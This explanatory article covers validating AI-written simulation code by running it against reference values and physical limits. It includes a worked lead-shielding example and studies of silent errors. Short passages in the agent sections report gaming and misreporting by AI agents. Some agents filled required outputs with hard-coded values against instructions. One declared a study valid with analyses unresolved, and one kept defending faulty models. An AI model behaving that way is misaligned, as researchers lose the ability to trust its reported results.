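# Simulation-in-the-loop validation of AI-generated scientific code

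## The checking loop, worked by hand

Simulation-in-the-loop validation checks scientific code written by a language model. A controlling program runs the code, compares the results with reference data and physical limits, and returns any mismatch to the model for repair. The method is needed because a program with a wrong sign or a missing factor may still run to the end and print a plausible number. Such a mistake is a *silent error*. An *execution check* misses it because it accepts any program that runs. Song and Liu (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, found that 41 to 60 percent of the runnable inputs that three language models wrote for one simulation package differed from an expert's reference.

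Two other kinds of check don't run the code. In *prompt-based validation*, a language model reads the code and judges it. A *rule-based static check* is a fixed program that inspects the code without using a language model. Whether running the code catches errors that these methods miss has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on what the results of the run are compared with.

### What the model writes

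A simulation is a calculation that imitates a physical system, such as air flowing over a wing, heat spreading through a plate, or radiation passing through a wall. The program that solves the underlying equations numerically is called the *solver*. Some scientists write their own, but many use an established solver and describe their problem in an *input file*.

PHITS, a widely used solver for radiation transport, reads such a file. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026), a set of test problems for language models, describes it as a text file of named sections. One section defines the source of the particles, others define the materials and the geometry, and another defines the *tally*, which specifies what to count and where. PHITS then releases simulated particles, tracks each one through the geometry, using random numbers to determine where it collides, and adds up the tallied quantity.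 This use of random sampling is called the Monte Carlo method. The format allows untidy layout, but a file whose tally has the wrong energy bins can run normally and produce meaningless numbers.

A language model can write either a simulation program or input files. In Shende and Camburn's system (*Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*, 2026), models turn a plain-language request into a complete Python program that animates the physics. Bamber and Wong (*Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, 2026) had a freely downloadable model write a particle-detector simulation with the Geant4 toolkit. Of 50 independent runs, 42 percent gave energy distributions statistically consistent with a reference simulation. Ji and Boriskina asked for input files instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved none of their 86 write-from-scratch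 problems unaided, but solved 49 when given the PHITS manual and a structured catalog of the input rules.

### The steps of the loop

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems for research, describes a common pattern in which a planner breaks up the task, tools carry out the pieces, and a verifier checks the results until they pass. For simulation code, the pattern has eight steps.

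1. A person or a model writes the *specification*, which states the problem: equations, conditions, parameters and wanted outputs. Shende and Camburn use one model-driven agent to describe the physics in words and another to turn the description into numbers and pass criteria.
2. The model generates a program or an input file from the specification.
3. The controlling program runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm, usually under a time limit. Shende and Camburn allow 30 seconds.
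4. A script extracts the quantity of interest from the output, such as a peak position or the share of particles that got through.
5. The script compares that quantity with a yardstick. A *reference check* uses a trusted value from a database, an experiment or an established solver. A *limit check* uses something that physics or mathematics requires, such as a bound or a conservation law.
6. The controlling program reports any mismatch to the model.
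7. The model revises its work. The fault may lie in the specification and not in the code, so Shende and Camburn's system first classifies the error and then sends the feedback to the agent responsible.
8. The loop stops when the result passes or the budget runs out.

One round of generating, checking and returning feedback is a *turn*. Loops are often limited to a few turns. Ji and Boriskina cap their agent at five repairs. Shende and Camburn allow five attempts at getting the code to run, and their published procedure then forwards the last repair without running the code again, so a loop can end without the code having passed its checks.

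Some loops run the code without checking its results against a reference. Ji and Boriskina's agent received the solver's error messages, the findings of a static check, and warnings about empty or implausible tallies. Ji and Boriskina used the reference solutions only to score the finished files, so the agent could not compare its results with a known answer as it worked.

### The oracle problem

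The comparison in step 5 depends on what software testers call an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a numerical result, the oracle is the yardstick together with its *tolerance*, the largest deviation that still counts as agreement. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. A tester runs it on 1900 and gets false. To judge that output, the tester has to know from some other source that 1900 was not a leap year.

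The calendar supplies that source. Scientific code often has no equivalent, and *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, lists the reasons. Scientists write much of this code to find unknown answers, so they have at best an approximate solution to compare against. The output may be too complex to work out in advance. Uncertainty in the underlying model can leave several defensible answers, and then the verdict may rest on an expert's opinion. Exploratory projects often begin without firm requirements. Even where a good reference value exists, rounding in computer arithmetic makes it hard to choose a tolerance.

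In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare an imperfect oracle with a ground truth that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is *sound* if it accepts only correct results, and *complete* if it accepts all correct results. In general, no practical oracle is both. A correct limit check, applied to exact results, is complete because a right answer never breaks a true physical bound. But it is not sound, because plenty of wrong answers also stay within the bound. Widening the tolerance of a reference check makes the check less sound, and narrowing the tolerance makes it less complete.

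Barr and colleagues also allow for partial oracles, which can check the output for some inputs but not others. Much scientific testing works this way. The developer tests the code on a case with a known answer, then uses it on a case without one. Kanewala and Bieman warn that testing code only on the problem it was first written for does not guarantee correct results on a different problem.

The reference values may also be wrong. Smith and Stabin (2012), in *Exposure Rate Constants and Lead Shielding Values*, published radiation data for more than 1,100 radioactive nuclides. They later reported that a bug in their code had replaced several correct conversion factors in the printed table with the value 0.876. A correct program would have failed a comparison with those entries, and a checking loop would have prompted the model to change correct code.

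### Verification and validation

Computational scientists distinguish *verification*, which checks whether the code solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, which checks whether those equations are the right ones for the phenomenon. A weather program can solve its equations to ten digits and still forecast badly because the equations leave out something important.

Confusing coding faults with model faults wastes effort. Kanewala and Bieman relay reports of scientists who thought they had to change the physics model or invent new algorithms, then discovered that small coding faults had caused the trouble. They also found that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, and so test the code to assess the model. A bad result then does not show which of the two is at fault.

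Kanewala and Bieman note that definitions of verification and validation vary even among computational scientists, and papers on AI-written code use the terms more loosely still. Ji and Boriskina describe two "verification tools" that provide "domain-specific validation". One checks for empty or implausible tallies, and the other compares the tally settings with the task. In Shende and Camburn's system, the "physics validator" is a vision-capable language model that examines eight frames of an animation and judges whether, for example, a wave moves smoothly from left to right. The "verifier" in Ren and colleagues' survey covers accuracy, consistency and scientific plausibility. The term "simulation-in-the-loop validation" is also loose, since many of the errors that such a loop can find are failures of verification. Because the labels are used so differently, a reader has to find out what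 each system compared with what before judging it.

### One centimeter of lead

A problem small enough for a pocket calculator shows how the checks divide the work. A user asks what share of gamma-ray photons with an energy of 600 keV (kiloelectronvolts) passes through 1 cm of lead. In a narrow beam, each thin layer of lead removes the same fraction of the photons that reach it, so the beam weakens exponentially:

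I / I₀ = exp[−(μ/ρ) × ρ × t]

Here I₀ is the intensity that enters, I the intensity that leaves without a collision, t the thickness and ρ the density. The mass attenuation coefficient, μ/ρ, measures how strongly the material removes photons of a given energy. *Tables of X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients and Mass Energy-Absorption Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1995) lists a coefficient of 0.1248 cm²/g for lead at 600 keV and a density of 11.35 g/cm³. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the tables and keeps an online edition.

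The exponent is 0.1248 × 11.35 × 1 = 1.416, and exp(−1.416) is 0.243, so about 24 percent of the photons get through. A rough mental check gives a similar result. With these values, about half a centimeter of lead halves the beam, so a full centimeter leaves about a quarter.

Now suppose a language model writes the calculation and a loop checks it. The limit is that the share must lie between 0 and 1. The reference is 0.243, with a tolerance of 0.005 chosen for the example.

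In the first turn, the model drops the minus sign and writes `exp(0.1248 * 11.35 * 1.0)`. The program runs and prints 4.12. This would mean more than four photons leave the lead for every one that enters, so the result fails the limit check. The model then receives a report with the value and the allowed range.

In the second turn, the model rewrites the line as `exp(-0.1248 * 1.0)`, which restores the sign but drops the density. The code now prints 0.883. A share of 88 percent is possible for some material, and the value passes the limit check. It fails the reference check because it is more than three times too high. The exponent now has units left over, but ordinary Python numbers carry no units, so running the code does not reveal the mistake.

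In the third turn the model writes `exp(-0.1248 * 11.35 * 1.0)`. The output is 0.243, both checks pass, and the loop stops.

The value of that last pass depends on where the 0.243 came from. If the checker computed it from the same formula and table as the code, the agreement confirms little beyond the arithmetic. A measured transmission would be a more independent check. Hubbell and Seltzer rearrange the formula so that a laboratory can obtain the coefficient from the intensities in front of and behind a sample. Their tabulated coefficients, however, rely heavily on theoretical values.

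The third program would also be wrong if the user wanted the radiation dose to a person standing behind the lead, with a wide beam striking the whole plate. Many photons that collide in the lead are deflected rather than absorbed, and some of them still reach the person from other parts of the plate. The narrow-beam formula counts them all as lost. Shielding engineers correct for this with a buildup factor, which the American Nuclear Society's *Gamma-Ray Attenuation Coefficients and Buildup Factors for Engineering Materials* (1991), a standard since withdrawn, defines as the ratio of the total radiation at a point to the part that arrives without a collision. Scattered photons can only add to that total, so the program understates the dose, which is the dangerous direction for a radiation shield. With a factor of 1.3, chosen only for illustration, the dose behind the lead would be about 32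 percent of the unshielded dose instead of 24.

The result must be possible, match a known value, and answer the user's question. The limit check rejected 4.12 as impossible, and the comparison with a known value exposed the missing density. Neither check tested whether the result answered the user's question, because both assumed a narrow beam. In the older vocabulary, the sign error and the missing density are failures of verification, while the missing scatter is a failure of validation, because the code correctly solves an equation that describes a different situation. A loop could also test for missing scatter using the American Nuclear Society's tabulated buildup factors for engineering materials, but someone would first have to write "wide beam" and "dose" into the specification.

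Ji and Boriskina encountered the reverse of this mistake when they asked Codex CLI, a general-purpose coding agent, to simulate a narrow gamma beam in lead. They gave it the PHITS manual and their catalog of input rules. The simulation produced an attenuation coefficient of 1.07 per centimeter, compared with 1.25 in NIST data. The lower coefficient implies that 34 percent of the photons pass through 1 cm of lead, instead of 29 percent. The solver worked properly, but the tally used to calculate the coefficient counted scattered photons as well as uncollided ones, and only the uncollided ones should count in this problem. Ji and Boriskina class this as a modeling choice, not an error in the transport calculation, and note that a different tally would remove the discrepancy. It is still a silent error for a user who needs the narrow-beam coefficient. No limit check would have caught it, nor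 would a reference check with a 15 percent tolerance.

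## Errors that leave a program running

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) grades the mistakes of AI agents as benign, loud or silent. A *benign* error departs from the instructions but leaves the result valid. A *loud* error is easy to notice because it crashes the program or produces something obviously unphysical, such as a negative density. A *silent* error gives no such sign.

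Park and colleagues ran a team of agents 30 times to compute how fast lithium ions spread through a battery electrolyte. Twenty-two runs were free of errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. When a single agent worked alone, 17 of 30 runs passed and 12 ended in silent errors. The remaining run had a loud error, an absurd diffusion rate caused by a wrong unit conversion. A check that only tested whether the code ran would have accepted all 13 of the single agent's failures.

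Anyone who knows that transmission is a share, and so cannot exceed 1, can see that the value of 4.12 in the lead example is impossible, but a script that feeds it into the next calculation will keep running.

### One setting, three outcomes

The same setting can produce all three grades of error. A molecular dynamics simulation moves atoms in time steps measured in femtoseconds (fs, millionths of a billionth of a second). Park and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a step of 2 fs. An agent that chooses 1 fs only wastes computing time. A step of 3 fs corrupts the thermodynamics without crashing the simulation, and a step of 10 fs crashes it at once.

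A molecular dynamics simulation can keep running with a time step too long to give correct results. *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (Asthagiri and Beck, 2023) reports this error in simulations of rigid water molecules at a set temperature of 298.15 K. In equilibrium, the molecules' movement from place to place and their rotation must have the same temperature. With a step of 0.5 fs, the two temperatures agreed to within 0.1 K. With 3 fs, the movement was at 300.6 K and the rotation at 295.3 K. Their average was still only 0.2 K from the target, so the overall temperature barely revealed the error. With a different thermostat, the part of the program that holds the temperature steady, the average was about 1 K too low at 2 fs. A discrepancy of that size first made Asthagiri suspicious.

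Small temperature errors can cause large errors in other computed quantities. With a 2 fs time step, the computed entropy change for opening a small cavity in the water was off by nearly 50 percent, but the free energy at room temperature was about right. Even the 2 fs step in the illustration is therefore too long for rigid water, though researchers have used it for decades.

A common test of numerical accuracy is to change the time step and check whether the result changes. *Large integration time-step in molecular dynamics simulation* (Asthagiri, 2026) shows how this test can mislead. Steps of 2 and 4 fs both exaggerated the attraction between two methane molecules in water, enough that they would associate roughly 10 and 28 percent more often, respectively. The two results could seem to be converging if compared only with each other. The error became clear only when they were compared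 with a run at 0.5 fs.

### Where the mistake sits

A silent error can occur in the equations, the conditions, the parameters, the numerical method or the interpretation of the result. Several of the examples below come from *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which asked coding agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 published physics papers.

A program with a *wrong equation* solves a different problem from the intended one. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced a set of interdependent equations for the particles in a nucleus with a simpler equation that assumes a fixed force field. The total binding energies and radii were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts), far outside the tolerance of 0.5 MeV. The program might have passed a reference check on the binding energy alone.

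A program with a *wrong condition* solves the right equation with the wrong geometry, boundary or starting state. One of Park and colleagues' agents misread another's log file and chose the wrong snapshot as the starting point for the main simulation.

A *wrong parameter or unit* may result from a misread symbol or a slip by a factor of 1,000. In a particle physics task, an agent mistook k, the original paper's symbol for the strength of the force between quarks, for κ, which is a different quantity in modern software.

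The time step belongs under *wrong numerical method*, which covers code that solves the right problem with the wrong procedure. In a laser task, an agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which converts frequencies into a signal in time. This shifted the pulse 500 fs from its correct position, and the output window contained almost all zeros.

Finally, a correct simulation can be followed by a *wrong reading of the result*. One example is the tally of scattered photons in Ji and Boriskina's narrow-beam simulation. Park and colleagues found a more frequent error when a model wrote 100 scripts to track how far lithium ions travel. Each script should have subtracted any drift of the whole system. All 100 had valid syntax, but 99 used an option that subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions alone, which is part of what the script is meant to measure.

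### A newcomer simulates graphene

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how such errors arise and survive over a whole project. The lead researcher had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. The researcher had also never used MOOSE, the open-source simulation framework for which Song and Liu had models write input files. The task was to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil. In this process, methane flows through a tube furnace at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, reacts on the hot copper and leaves carbon behind.

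The researcher worked with two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, under three conditions. In the first, the researcher asked for the complete simulation in a single prompt. Neither assistant produced a version that converged, so these failures were obvious. In the other two, the assistants built the model in six stages, either without help from the literature or with four instructions drawn from it, such as the exact form of the transport equation. Chiang and He set a criterion for each stage in advance, and the researcher had to confirm independently that it was met before moving on.

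| Stage | What the model contains | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport, no reaction | No change in the methane share anywhere |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centerline twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in the heated zone as its density falls |
| 5 | Transport with varying density, no reaction | Mass conserved within 1%; no change in the methane share |
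| 6 | Reaction on the copper | Coverage between 0 and 1; methane balance within 0.3%; Stage 5 result returns when the reaction is off |

Convergence doesn't show that a simulation is correct. A solver converges when its numbers satisfy the equations in the input file to within a small residual, which can happen even when those equations are wrong.

In Stage 3, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 m/s, but the correct value is 3.45 m/s. The furnace receives 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, measured at standard temperature and pressure. At 300 K and the furnace's low pressure, this gas takes up about 1,040 times as much space, or 1,750 cm³ per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 3.45 m/s. The same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT may have used the volume of the hot gas at the cold inlet. Chiang and He do not give a cause.

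The Stage 3 criterion could not expose the mistake because it tests the ratio of centerline speed to inlet speed, which can be two at any inlet speed. Stage 4 also compares relative changes, and a mass balance holds at any speed. The error was found at the sixteenth prompt of Stage 6. Chiang and He say it survived 13 prompts, though their stage counts imply more than 20. Only the hand calculation exposes it, and the workflow they now recommend includes that calculation.

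The criterion itself is also flawed. The factor of two applies to a round pipe, but the factor is 1.5 for flow between flat plates, which a flat two-dimensional model represents. Chiang and He say they used such a model, in which a correct flow would fail the test.

**False methane depletion.** Another error was in the term for how the flowing gas carries methane. Conservation of mass requires this term to include the gas density ρ, so the correct form is ∇·(ρuY), where u is the velocity and Y is methane's share of the mass. The divergence, ∇·, measures how much more flows out of a small region than into it. Without the literature instructions, both assistants left out the density and used ∇·(uY).

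At constant density the omission is harmless. In this furnace the gas warms by 970 K, its density falls about fourfold and it speeds up. The product rule shows the consequence:

∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y(∇·u)

If the methane is evenly mixed, the first term on the right is zero, but the second is not, because the velocity of an expanding gas has positive divergence, here about 100 per second. The equation therefore removes methane wherever the gas expands, even without a reaction. In the correct form, the fall in density offsets the rise in speed, so the extra term vanishes.

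The resulting dip in methane was less than 1 percent, but it looked like the effect of a reaction because it was centered on the copper, where a real reaction would consume the gas. Effectively removing transport by the flow to suppress the dip made the error larger. Diffusion then dominated, and the methane share fell to about 27 percent of its inlet value, a false depletion that also looked like the effect of a reaction.

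The no-reaction test in Stage 5 exposes the error, because no methane should disappear while the reaction is off. The test needs a tight tolerance, however, since the smaller dip would fall within the 1 percent that Stage 5 allows for mass conservation. Chiang and He now recommend a limit of 0.01 percent for the no-reaction test, which the corrected equations met.

Claude made its most persistent error in Stage 6, with the literature instructions in place. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), where θ is the share of the surface already covered. Claude's first version lacked this factor, which slows growth as the copper fills up, and the surface filled while the methane showed no detectable change. Claude defended the result by citing a low Damköhler number, the ratio of the reaction rate to the gas transport rate. When this ratio is far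 below 1, the reaction is too slow to noticeably reduce the methane supply.

Later revisions restored the factor but contained other faults, including a reaction boundary that had no effect, a fixed methane concentration and a unit error. In the third revision, an inverted density formula caused 98.5 percent of the copper to be covered within half a second, about 200 times too fast. Claude defended all three revisions with the same argument, and only made it more elaborate when questioned further. The argument was hard to refute because even the corrected model of this reactor uses up very little methane, so the same explanation fitted both the wrong versions and the right one.

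The runaway version also passed the Stage 6 checks on coverage and methane balance. Coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the methane balanced almost to the limit of the computer's precision. The error showed in the speed. Dividing the number of carbon sites per unit area by the deposition rate gives a rough time for filling the surface. Chiang and He, who proposed this check only afterward, put the time on the order of 100 seconds, while the values they list for the GPT models give nearly 900. Half a second is far too short by either estimate.

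The criteria fixed beforehand could expose the faulty transport term, but not the inlet speed or the runaway coverage. Setting criteria early keeps a researcher from adjusting them to suit a result, but it does not help with mistakes that nobody foresaw. The literature instructions reduced the prompts needed for Stage 6 from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, yet silent errors still occurred.

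The evidence comes from one person working on one reactor over 71 prompts, so it can't show how common such errors are. The same researcher classified the failures without independent reviewers, and the GPT version changed partway through. Some of the savings may reflect practice, because the same person worked under every condition. Chiang and He also did not calibrate the reaction rates against measured growth, so their final model is consistent with the physics they specified but does not yet predict how fast graphene grows in the real furnace.

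### When the output looks wrong

In the graphene project, a person noticed the suspicious coverage and questioned it. Agents working alone seldom do this. Qiu and colleagues gave each agent a paper and a sandbox, then compared the agent's numbers with results physicists had obtained by reproducing the paper themselves. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 percent for understanding the method but only 21 percent for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any of the 30 papers.

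Those scores date from March 2026, and newer models may do better. Qiu and colleagues' more lasting finding is that when something goes wrong without an error message, the agent "almost never reasons backward from the anomaly" to its cause. The agent usually accepted the output, and they rarely saw it compare intermediate values with known limits or try the code on a simple case with a known answer.

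In several tasks, an agent wrote plausible simulation code, but when the code crashed or converged slowly, the agent filled the required files using a simple formula or fixed values. The instructions explicitly prohibited this. In one task, the plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew exponential curves from constants typed into the code, and some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude. Fabricated output like this passes an execution check, as does output affected by honest mistakes.

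A more recent agent also overstated what it had achieved. In *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026), a test of molecular dynamics studies, Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score. Its three repeated runs agreed on how molecules arrange themselves around the ions. But in all three, the agent declared the study valid while required analyses of how the ions move collectively remained unresolved.

### A human baseline from the 1990s

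Human programmers make silent errors too. In 1994, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts published a comparison of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, the echoes that geologists use to search for oil and gas. Competing companies had written the packages independently in Fortran. Every package received the same data and applied the same 14 published algorithms, and a 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the settings (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*).

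After the first step, which only read and reformatted the data, the packages agreed to about six significant figures. By the time the data reached the geologist, the packages agreed to only one or two, although some of the geologists' conclusions required three. Differences between computers could not explain this, because a single package run on different machines still agreed to four figures. Some outputs were shifted by one or two positions, which typically indicates a counting error in the code. The remaining differences tended to follow the structure of the data, so they could be mistaken for real geological features. Hatton warned that a company might drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, quotes the original paper's estimate that disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code.

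These figures describe software from the early 1990s and do not give an error rate that can be compared with those of today's models. Nearly twenty years later, Hatton argued in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, without new measurements, that the lesson still held because the language, the testing methods and the programmers had changed little. But Wilson also describes a 2019 comparison in which five programs for mapping the seafloor, given the same data, again produced results that differed greatly.

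Hatton and Roberts also tried a manual version of the checking loop. They reported discrepancies to the developers of several packages, and each time the developers found a fault whose correction removed the discrepancy. Some of these faults had gone unnoticed for years. Each correction brought the packages' outputs into closer agreement, but Hatton notes that nobody knew what they were converging to, because the rock layers were inaccessible and even drilling a well would disturb them.

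## Checking code without running it

Some silent errors are visible in the code itself. In the lead example, the missing density left the exponent with units it should not have had. A program that tracks units would reject that line before anyone ran it. A language model reading the line might or might not notice the missing density.

Language-model review and rule-based checking are both called static validation, but they can detect different errors. A language model can compare code with a request written in ordinary language and draw on anything it learned in training, so the errors it might find are not limited to a fixed list. However, it may miss any particular error, and rewording the question can change its answer. A rule-based check gives the same result on the same file every time, but it finds only what its rules cover. To check whether a file matches the request, it also needs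 a person or a model to write the request in a form that a program can compare, such as numbers, equation terms and boundary conditions.

### A model's opinion of the code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, prompted five language models to decide whether solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks met the written requirements. Each task had one correct and one buggy solution. When asked for just a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 2 to 7 percent of the buggy solutions, depending on the task set, but it also rejected 26 to 59 percent of the correct ones.

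Models often rejected more correct code when asked for more explanation. On one set of about 500 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 184 correct solutions when it gave only a verdict. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix for any rejected code, wrong rejections rose to 451, while wrong acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed much less, and on one task set a Mistral model accepted buggy code more often when it had to explain its verdict.

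Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without a testable example, and another 14 percent relied on a requirement that was not in the task. In a checking loop, each of these rejections would lead a model to change code that was already correct.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and pass faulty code. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), models judged whether programs had formal properties, such as always stopping or using memory safely. Their mistakes included 1,069 missed violations and 148 false alarms. The ratio partly reflects how many violations the test contained, but the most common cause of error, missing an edge case, is a real weakness of judging code by reading it.

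Neither study used scientific code, and the models that Jin and Chen tested are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Still, verdicts that shift this much with the wording of the prompt need to be calibrated on code known to be right as well as code known to be wrong, because GPT-4o would have looked nearly perfect in a test with only buggy code.

### Reading the equation off the input

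Song and Liu used a rule-based *verifier*, a program that works out which equations an input file encodes and compares them with the intended ones. Their test set, MooseBench, contains 220 simulation requests on heat conduction, porous flow, elasticity and related topics, each with an expert-written reference input file for MOOSE.

This works because a MOOSE input file lists the terms in the equation. MOOSE multiplies each equation by a test function, ψ, and integrates over the domain to get its *weak form*. Each *kernel* in the file adds one known integral to the weak form, and each boundary-condition object either fixes a value or adds an integral over the boundary.

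Song and Liu illustrate this with the steady flow of a fluid through porous rock, where the pressure p obeys

−∇·((K/μ)∇p) = 0

Here K is the permeability of the rock and μ the viscosity of the fluid. Multiplying by ψ and integrating by parts gives

∫ ∇ψ·(K/μ)∇p dΩ − ∫ ψ(K/μ)∇p·n dΓ = 0

The first integral is over the volume Ω, and the second is over the boundary Γ, with outward normal n. The input file supplies the pieces as follows.

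| In the input file | What it encodes |
|---|---|
| Kernel `DarcyFluxPressure` acting on `pressure` | The volume integral |
| Material property `conductivity` = 1e-9 | K/μ, from 10⁻¹² m² divided by 10⁻³ Pa·s |
| `pressure` fixed at 1.0e6 on the left | p = 1 million pascals there |
| `pressure` fixed at 0 on the right | p = 0 there |
| No entry for the other boundaries | No flow through them |

The last row shows that leaving out the boundary object also sets a boundary condition. The boundary integral is then zero, which makes the wall impermeable.

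Suppose a model omits the division by viscosity and enters 1e-12 as the coefficient. The file runs and the pressure is correct, because a constant factor cancels from this equation when the boundaries either fix the pressure or block the flow. Only the flow rate is wrong, by a factor of 1,000. A reference check on the pressure would pass, but comparing the two coefficients would reveal the error.

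The verifier uses a table of 130 kernel classes to translate each kernel into a type of term, the variable it acts on, its coefficient and the region where it applies. It treats boundary and initial conditions similarly, and records whether the problem is steady or changes with time. It then puts the result into a standard form, for example by adding two diffusion terms that the file lists separately.

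The verifier compares each item in the file with the reference and marks it satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. An item stays unresolved if the file uses an object missing from the table, or if the verifier cannot recover a value, such as a coefficient that comes from tabulated data. An input counts as satisfied only if it has no unresolved items, so gaps in the table do not lead to false approvals.

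### Testing the verifier

Song and Liu tested the verifier by making changes with known effects to the expert references. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting one term into two, and none changed the verdict. A simpler program that compared objects and parameters directly, without translating the code into equations, would have flagged 742 of these rewrites as errors.

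Song and Liu also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 and left nine unresolved, and the other 18 were deletions that left no equation to reconstruct. When Song and Liu solved a sample in MOOSE, all 77 harmless rewrites reproduced the original solution, and 75 of 80 comparable harmful changes altered it.

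These results are strong, but the setting was favorable. Song and Liu had thought of the kinds of alterations they tested, and their documented table covers 762 of the 766 kernel terms in the references. The audit also can't reveal a mistake in a reference. Song and Liu found that 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 references had the wrong sign, because MOOSE treats a positive coefficient as consumption. They corrected the signs before computing their results. With the old references, the verifier would have rejected correct inputs.

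### Inputs that run and are wrong

For three models that wrote each input in one attempt from the request alone, 41 to 60 percent of runnable inputs violated the reference. Song and Liu later tested newer models, which first wrote down the specification to implement. The table shows both groups. Each model received all 220 requests, and the runnable inputs in neither column had only unresolved items.

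| Model | Runnable inputs that violated the reference | Runnable inputs that satisfied every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 of 145 (41%) | 59 of 145 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 66 of 112 (59%) | 33 of 112 (29%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55 of 91 (60%) | 30 of 91 (33%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73 of 110 (66%) | 29 of 110 (26%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97 of 143 (68%) | 37 of 143 (26%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 40 of 133 (30%) | 75 of 133 (56%) |

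"Runnable" is a loose category here that includes any input for which MOOSE started solving before the first error or reported no error within two seconds. The violation rate was nearly the same for inputs that ran to completion. In the first group, 39 to 56 percent of these violated the reference. Among the 180 violating inputs from that group, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition; some had both.

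Song and Liu ran all the OpenAI models with reasoning switched off, and no model could consult documentation or correct its first attempt. The percentages therefore probably overstate the error rate of an agent that can reason, consult documentation and revise its code, especially since documentation made a large difference in Ji and Boriskina's tests with PHITS. Newer models also differ widely, with GPT-6.1 Terra at 30 percent and GPT-6 Sol at 68 percent under the same restrictions.

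A difference from the reference matters only if it changes the answer. Song and Liu therefore solved the first group's inputs for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions at points chosen in advance. Of 63 comparable inputs with a violation, 56 gave solutions that were off by more than 1 percent. The median relative error was 1.93, where a solution with the wrong sign on every value would have an error of 2. Of 48 inputs that the verifier had approved, only 6 gave solutions that were off by more than 1 percent, and the median error was about 0.004 percent.

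The exceptions show the limits of the method. One input flagged as a violation was a false alarm, because it described an elastic bar with an equivalent diffusion equation that the verifier could not match to the original. Two approved inputs gave results that differed from the reference by about 100 percent, even though their equations, coefficients and boundary conditions matched. The concentration in these problems changes within a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the mesh cells were 1 to 5 mm. Neither the model's simulation nor the reference resolved the layer, so they disagreed and neither is reliable.

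The verifier does not assess the mesh, solver convergence or discretization error, which is the error from replacing a continuous equation with a finite number of cells. A static rule could still catch some of these problems. The thickness of the layer is roughly √(D/k), where D is the diffusivity and k the reaction rate, and both numbers are in the input file. A rule could compare this length with the cell size and warn if the mesh is too coarse.

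*GranularGPT* (2026), a system that sets up simulations of grains and powders, has a rule of this kind for the time step. Before a run, it applies the Rayleigh criterion, which limits the step according to how quickly a surface wave crosses a particle. It corrects an isolated inconsistency only if doing so leaves the physical model unchanged, and otherwise reports the problem to the user. Such a rule could catch a time step too long for stability, but a stable step can still give inaccurate results, as the 2 fs step did for rigid water.

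### Repair against a wrong specification

In everyday use there is no expert reference, because a user who had one would not need the model to write the input file. Song and Liu therefore tested whether the verifier helps when the specification comes from the model itself. Each of seven models extracted a structured specification from the request and then wrote an input file. Starting from that same file each time, the model made one repair with an instruction to review the file, one with the log of the run, and one with the verifier's report.

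The first condition, the self-check, is prompt-based validation applied to scientific code. Song and Liu scored each file from 0 to 1 by the share of checks it satisfied, weighted by severity. For the five OpenAI models, the self-check raised the average score by only 0.004 to 0.021.

Some models scored higher after the verifier's report than after the self-check, and others scored lower. The table gives the difference (report minus self-check), first with the model's own specification and then with the expert's.

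| Model | Own specification | Expert specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.024 | +0.025 |

Song and Liu tested the other three models only with their own specifications. The report improved Qwen3-32B's result by 0.024, but the differences for GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-14B were too small to show whether it helped.

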